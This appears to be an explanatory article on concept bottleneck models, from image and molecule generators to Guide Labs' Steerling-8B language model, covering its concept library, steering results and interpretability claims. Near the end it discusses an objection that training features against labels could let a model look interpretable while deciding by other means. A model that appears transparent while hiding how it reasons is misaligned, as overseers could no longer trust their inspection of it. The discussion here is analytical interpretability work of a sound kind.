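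The second method, the concept controller, stays outside the generator. It is a network Ω that predicts the concepts from the internal vector *z*. To steer, the controller searches for a small change δ to the vector that minimises

*L*(Ω(*z* + δ), *c*\*)

where *c*\* is the list of wanted concept values and *L* measures how far the predictions are from it. No entry of δ may be larger than a limit ε in either direction, which keeps the new image close to the old one. The generator then builds the image from *z* + δ.

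The controller begins as a probe, and a generator may not use what a probe detects. The steering step addresses this, because if a smile appears after the change, the altered part of the vector affects the image. But the search method comes from adversarial attacks, which change a classifier's answer without visibly changing the picture. It could change Ω's answer in the same way, so a separate classifier or a person has to judge the result.

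On Celeb-A, Kulkarni and colleagues report steerability 23% higher on average than the original design's, with training 4 to 15 times faster. The speedup is plausible because the generator needs no further training.

Balaji and colleagues trained a bottleneck and a concept controller on the same molecule generator, where the controller's lead did not consistently hold. With ten concepts, the bottleneck switched a concept on in about 32% of cases and the controller in 19% or 20%. With 35 concepts, the two were about equal at switching concepts on, and the controller was better at switching them off. A larger ε made the controller succeed more often but also changed more of the other concepts. On one list of ten concepts, raising ε from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the success rate from 13% to 19% and reduced the share of other concepts that kept their values from 78% to 67%.

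### Unwanted changes to other concepts

The same study compared the bottleneck with a conditional version of the generator. The training data, QM9, contains about 134,000 small organic molecules. Balaji and colleagues used two lists of ten concepts and two of 35. For one list of each length, they chose concepts that were not strongly correlated. The table shows the results, as percentages, of switching on one concept at a time.

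| Concept list | Success, bottleneck | Success, conditional | Others kept, bottleneck | Others kept, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 concepts | 32.0 | 16.1 | 54.8 | 78.2 |
| 10 uncorrelated | 32.5 | 25.1 | 62.9 | 75.3 |
| 35 concepts | 17.8 | 15.4 | 71.4 | 79.2 |
| 35 uncorrelated | 13.5 | 15.1 | 72.7 | 79.0 |

The bottleneck was clearly better at producing the wanted concept with ten concepts, but not with 35. In the image experiments, the GAN's advantage had grown with the number of concepts. The conditional model preserved more of the other concepts on every list, whether concepts were switched on or off.

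On the first list, the bottleneck did little better than replacing the molecule with a random one. Random replacement would preserve about half of the other concepts and produce the wanted concept in roughly 35% of cases, counting as failures the 30% or so of generated molecules that were chemically invalid. The bottleneck did better when switching concepts off, succeeding 47% of the time.

When Balaji and colleagues instead moved to the nearest combination of concepts found in the training data, the bottleneck produced the wanted concept more often than the conditional model on all four lists, but still preserved fewer of the other concepts. This shows why a success rate alone is a poor measure of control. We can't tell from these results how the original CB layer would perform, because their bottleneck lacks paired embeddings.

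The bottleneck also brought the set of generated molecules closer to the real ones. The Fréchet ChemNet distance, the counterpart of FID for molecules, fell from 6.60 to between 4.49 and 6.14. The share of valid molecules was 74% without the bottleneck and between 69% and 74% with it.

For images, the most informative outside evidence comes from a system for editing real photographs. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, put a concept bottleneck in the middle of a U-Net, as in the original diffusion design. They add some noise to a photograph, change a concept and let the model remove the noise. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the changed concepts and once with those it infers for itself. Its final prediction is

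(1 + *w*) × (prediction with changed concepts) − *w* × (prediction with inferred concepts)

Setting *w* to 3, as in the main test, exaggerates the effect of the change. A mask confines the edit to the parts of the image that most affect the concept.

This system flipped the wanted attribute in 97.9% of photographs. The figure is not comparable with CB-Diffusion's 13.8%, because the starting images, guidance and training all differ. Oueslati and colleagues gave the network the true concept values during training, so its later part learned to follow values supplied from outside. Still, the result suggests that the low original scores are not an inherent limit of placing a bottleneck inside a U-Net. A competing method without a bottleneck flipped the attribute in 99.8% of cases but altered the photographs more.

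The success of steering depended heavily on which concepts occur together in the training data. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to photographs of women, their system succeeded in 1.3% of cases and the competing method in 75%. They regard their system's low rate as a strength, because bearded women are rare in Celeb-A and the competing method's beards looked pasted on. But for a user who asked for a beard, the steering failed. Switching on "male" also removed makeup but left long hair in place, since some men in Celeb-A have long hair. The labels can be correct and the concept probabilities accurate even when the generator fails to produce a combination, so neither kind of debugging test would detect this fault, and a developer would have to try the combination to find it.

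## How did the idea reach language models?

Ismail and colleagues tested their 2024 design only on images and acknowledged that it was unclear what the concepts should be for text. A page of text has a subject, a tone, a purpose and many smaller ideas, and there was no standard list of them to train on.

Proteins were an easier place to start because biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and can already name and measure many of its properties. Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, trained models of 24 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in hidden letters in these strings, using 718 concepts that included biological function, species and molecular weight. To steer a model, the researchers hid 5% of a protein's letters, changed a concept's value and had the model fill the gaps. On 14 properties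 that software can compute from the sequence, the wanted property changed about three times as much as it did in conditional models of similar size. Some of the lead over one of these baselines may come from the choice of letters, because the researchers hid random letters for that baseline but hid the letters that most affected the property for the bottleneck model, which alone roughly doubled the effect.

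The protein model also has a simpler concept bottleneck layer. This layer multiplies one learned vector for each concept by the concept's predicted value, and a single linear layer turns the result into predictions. A biologist can therefore read from the linear layer's weights which amino acids a concept makes more likely.

### A concept library for text

Aya Ismail and Julius Adebayo worked on both papers and co-founded Guide Labs. Adebayo's *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) describes the company's aim as building models that people can audit and steer from the start, instead of reverse-engineering finished ones. In February 2026, Guide Labs released a language model with 8 billion parameters and published *Steerling-8B* alongside it. The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in June, and an arXiv version in August.

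Most language models write from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, instead starts with a block of 64 blank positions and fills them in one by one, beginning with the token it is most confident about, before moving to the next block.

To obtain concepts for text, Guide Labs built a labelling system called Atlas, which works in three stages:

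1. Mistral Small, an existing language model, tagged 44 million short passages with phrases for their topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. Atlas grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral Small named the rest, and Atlas merged near-duplicates.
3. Guide Labs trained a smaller model to assign the resulting concepts to any passage, and used it to label the training text, about 11 billion passages.

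The library has 33,732 concepts, and nearly all of them are topics. About 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups, and only eight concern alignment.

These labels are less certain than "smiling" in a photograph. On passages not used in training, the assigned concepts averaged 2.94 on a scale where 1 means absent, 3 moderately present and 5 central to the text. Mistral Small, which had also written the original tags, gave these scores. Human raters gave slightly higher scores on small samples from the first two stages.

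Guide Labs also tested the concept names on people. Raters saw the words most typical of a concept and scored how well several names fitted them. Across 34 concepts, the Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants had written. This suggests that the names make sense to people, but the comparison did not measure whether Atlas attaches them to the right passages.

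### The last hidden state as a sum

A language model's last layer produces a vector, called the hidden state, for each position in the text. An output head compares the hidden state with a vector for each token in the vocabulary and gives each token a score. The higher the score, the more likely the model is to choose that token.

Steerling-8B has a concept module between the last layer and the output head. It rebuilds the hidden state *h* as

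*h* = *k* + *u* + *r*

Here *k* is the sum of the known concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its concept's probability. The second term, *u*, is the same sum over 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels. The residual *r* is what the first two terms leave out.

The output head is linear, so each token's score splits into the same three parts. In an invented example, the token "tenant" receives 1.8 from the known concepts, 0.7 from the unknown concepts and 0.1 from the residual, for a total score of 2.6. If the concept "tenancy law" supplies 1.5 of the 1.8, deleting only that term lowers the score to 1.1. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position, which keeps the list readable.

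Steerling-8B keeps the image generators' labelled concepts, unknown channel and penalty on overlap, but most of the details are different.

| | Image generators | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | Up to 155 | 33,732 |
| Labels | For each image | For each passage |
| Concept vectors | Two per concept, computed for each image | One per concept, the same for every text |
| Combination | Joined end to end | Added together |
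| Unknown channel | One vector | 101,196 unknown concepts and a residual |
| Discouraging overlap | Orthogonality loss | Covariance penalty |
| Position | At the generator's input or inside it | After the last layer |

The labels cover whole passages, but the model estimates the probability of a concept at every token. Training therefore combines these estimates into the probability that the concept appears at least once in the passage. If the probabilities at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the combined probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The model can satisfy a label by detecting the concept at any one token.

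Two of the changes should reduce problems in the original layer. First, a concept's vector no longer varies with the input, so it can't carry extra details about a particular text. Only the concept probability can, and because it is graded, some leakage is still possible. Second, the covariance penalty would detect the duplicate "smiling" signal that the orthogonality loss misses when the two copies lie at right angles. But it measures only linear relationships, so the unknown concepts could still duplicate a known one in a nonlinear form.

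The residual makes the bottleneck less strict. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a design without it, in which the output head received only *k* + *u*. Guide Labs later compared the two versions in a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, was about 0.36 with the residual and about 0.31 without it, so the company kept the residual.

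As a result, the three terms always add up to the original hidden state, so unless someone intervenes, the output head receives the same vector it would without the concept module. The sum would be exact even if the concept vectors were meaningless, because the residual would make up the difference. If the concepts are useful, it is because of the training. Guide Labs randomly blanked out part of the residual and sometimes replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones, so the model had to learn to use the concepts.

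Guide Labs offers two other kinds of attribution, neither of which is an exact sum. One estimates how much each token of the prompt influenced the output by comparing it with the blank token used throughout training. The other retrieves training passages that resemble the output. The February announcement described these passages as the data that "drove the output", but the technical report describes them only as similar to it. Users can explore the model through Clarity, a platform Guide Labs introduced in June 2026.

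### The cost in capability

To measure the penalty for adding the concept module, Guide Labs trained four families of smaller models: ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the module. The training budgets it lists run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although the company describes the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations.

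Guide Labs concludes that the module adds a small, fixed offset to the loss (the model's prediction error), but the fitted curves differ slightly, with the offset shrinking as compute increases. For left-to-right models, ten times the compute reduced the loss by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For diffusion models, the reductions were about 11% and 15%. The offset probably shrank because the same large concept library raised the loss most in the smallest models. The module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B.

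This is good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow within the tested range. The experiment didn't measure the penalty at 8 billion parameters, because it included no pair of models that large. However, a fit to the small concept models predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well: it gave 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72.

The comparison with other companies' models is less favourable. The table shows the average score on seven benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, before instruction tuning.

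| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | About 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | About 16 | 60.0 |

Guide Labs says Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of these models on average, which is roughly right. But the closest match is LLaDA, also a diffusion model of the same size, which scored ten points higher with about twice the compute. The models also differ in training data, so the concept module may not be the cause of the gap. All the competitors are also old by 2026 standards.

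Steerling-8B still scored lower than LLaDA after both had undergone instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% and LLaDA 54.7%.

### Four measures of interpretability

Guide Labs also claims that interpretability improves with scale, and tracks it with four measures:

- Concept loss measures how far the predicted concepts are from the Atlas labels.
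- Independence loss measures the linear overlap between known and unknown concepts.
- Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts instead of the residual, ignoring plus and minus signs.
- Known concept alignment is a rating from 1 to 5, by Mistral Small, of how well the tokens that a concept favours match its name.

All four improved with compute in both kinds of model, but compute alone explained only half to three-quarters of the variation. The results for Steerling-8B after each stage of training are below. Mid-training was a shorter, later stage that fixed some of the main run's faults.

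| Measure | Main training | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The low concept loss is hard to interpret because Atlas assigned about eight of its 33,732 concepts to each held-out passage, so a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would also have a loss of about 0.002. A ranking test gives better evidence that Steerling-8B detects concepts. The model scored 96.2% at ranking passages with a concept above passages without it, where guessing would score 50%.

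Concept contribution has a different limitation. It counts known and unknown concepts together, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction the known concepts explain. In the invented example above, it would be 2.5 out of 2.6, or 96%, even if the unknown concepts supplied nearly all of the 2.5.

The independence loss rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, which the small trial runs had not predicted, and rose again during instruction tuning. Whether the mid-trained model did better than expected depends on which forecast is used. A fit based on compute alone predicted 2.16, and one that treated model size and training data separately predicted 0.62.

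The unknown concepts have no names until someone inspects the tokens they make more likely. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) identified some for British spelling, typing errors and broken characters. On Guide Labs' own coherence measure, most unknown concepts scored around 0.20 to 0.30 and most known ones around 0.35 to 0.45. Naming a concept this way is post-hoc, even though the model learned the concept's vector during training.

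### Steering text

A user could steer the model by editing the final sum, but Guide Labs' main method adds a concept's vector earlier, to the hidden states at the blank positions in every layer from a chosen one onwards. The later layers then process the altered states before they reach the concept module. The exact sum gives a concept's contribution at the output head, but users can't predict from it how those layers will respond.

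The first test, after the main training run, covered 72 randomly chosen concepts. For each, Steerling-8B continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and Mistral Small gave the result one rating from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and another for writing quality. The harmonic mean of the two ratings is low if either is low. For comparison, Guide Labs also tried putting the concept's name and description in the prompt.

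| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but produced worse text, so prompting had the better combined score. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept module, however strongly Guide Labs injected them. The company attributes this to the lack of injected vectors during training.

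Guide Labs therefore added short practice phases to mid-training, in which it injected a concept and rewarded the model for activating that concept and favouring its typical words. This improved both ratings, but the combined score was still slightly below the earlier score for prompting.

Steering also lowered quality in a February evaluation, *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), which tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. The concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the quality score fell from 1.633 to 1.371. The evaluation did not include prompting as a comparison, and its scores can't be compared with those in the table because its design was different.

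To suppress a concept, Guide Labs pushes the hidden states in the opposite direction and lowers the final scores of the tokens that the concept favours. It leaves other tokens' scores alone because subtracting the concept's whole contribution would raise the scores of tokens the concept disfavours. When the company tried subtracting the whole contribution for academic publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using attribution to find the concepts behind a harmful output and then suppressing them.

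### Is the model inherently interpretable?

Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand every part of Steerling-8B. It calls a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of attribution, when five conditions hold:

- The parts that the attribution names take part in computing the output.
- The attribution correctly predicts the effect of an intervention.
- Training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention.
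- Each concept's description matches what its vector encodes.
- The concepts account for a stated share of the prediction, and the developers report the rest.

For edits to the final sum, the first two conditions hold by arithmetic. For steering through earlier layers, the second condition is unproven, and the third did not hold until mid-training. The fourth is met to a degree, with an alignment rating of 3.77. The fifth holds only if unknown concepts count towards the share.

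The conditions also don't cover most of the computation. The concept module comes after all 32 layers of the network, which remain as opaque as those of any other language model. If "tenancy law" raises the score of "tenant", the attribution shows that the concept was active at the last step, but not how the model came to activate it or whether an earlier layer had already determined the output.

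Soon after the release, LessWrong user simulus raised a related objection in *simulus shortform*. The post about *Steerling-8B* compares the concept module to a sparse autoencoder, a tool applied after training to split a model's hidden states into many separate features. It argues that training those features to match labels is an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model against the tool that people use to inspect it. The model might then look interpretable even though the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The post is tentative and invites correction.

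The objection is too strong if taken literally, because deleting a concept from the final sum changes the scores. A narrower version is harder to dismiss. Training on the labels rewards the model for recognising what a passage is about, so its earlier layers could choose the next words in some other way and also activate the matching concepts. The concepts would then be accurate and contribute to the scores without explaining the choice.

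Some of Guide Labs' evidence counts against this. Removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the output head can work mostly from concepts. But that test kept the unknown concepts, and a stricter one would remove them too. The steering results also suggest that the concept vectors affect what the model writes. The steering results from before mid-training are more informative, because the model had not yet been trained to respond to injections. At that stage, steering had an effect for all but about a third of the concepts.

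One of Guide Labs' own trials suggests that learning to predict text well does not by itself keep a concept's vector close to its name. When the company gradually stopped substituting labelled concepts for predicted ones in a small model, the alignment rating stalled near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 when it kept substituting them half the time. In Steerling-8B, the company stopped the substitutions only during mid-training, and the rating did not fall.

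All of Steerling-8B's benchmark, scaling, interpretability and steering results come from Guide Labs. Mistral Small helped create the concepts and judged their alignment and the steering, so a bias in that model could affect all three. Because the weights are public, other researchers can repeat the steering tests with different judges and remove the known and unknown concepts separately.
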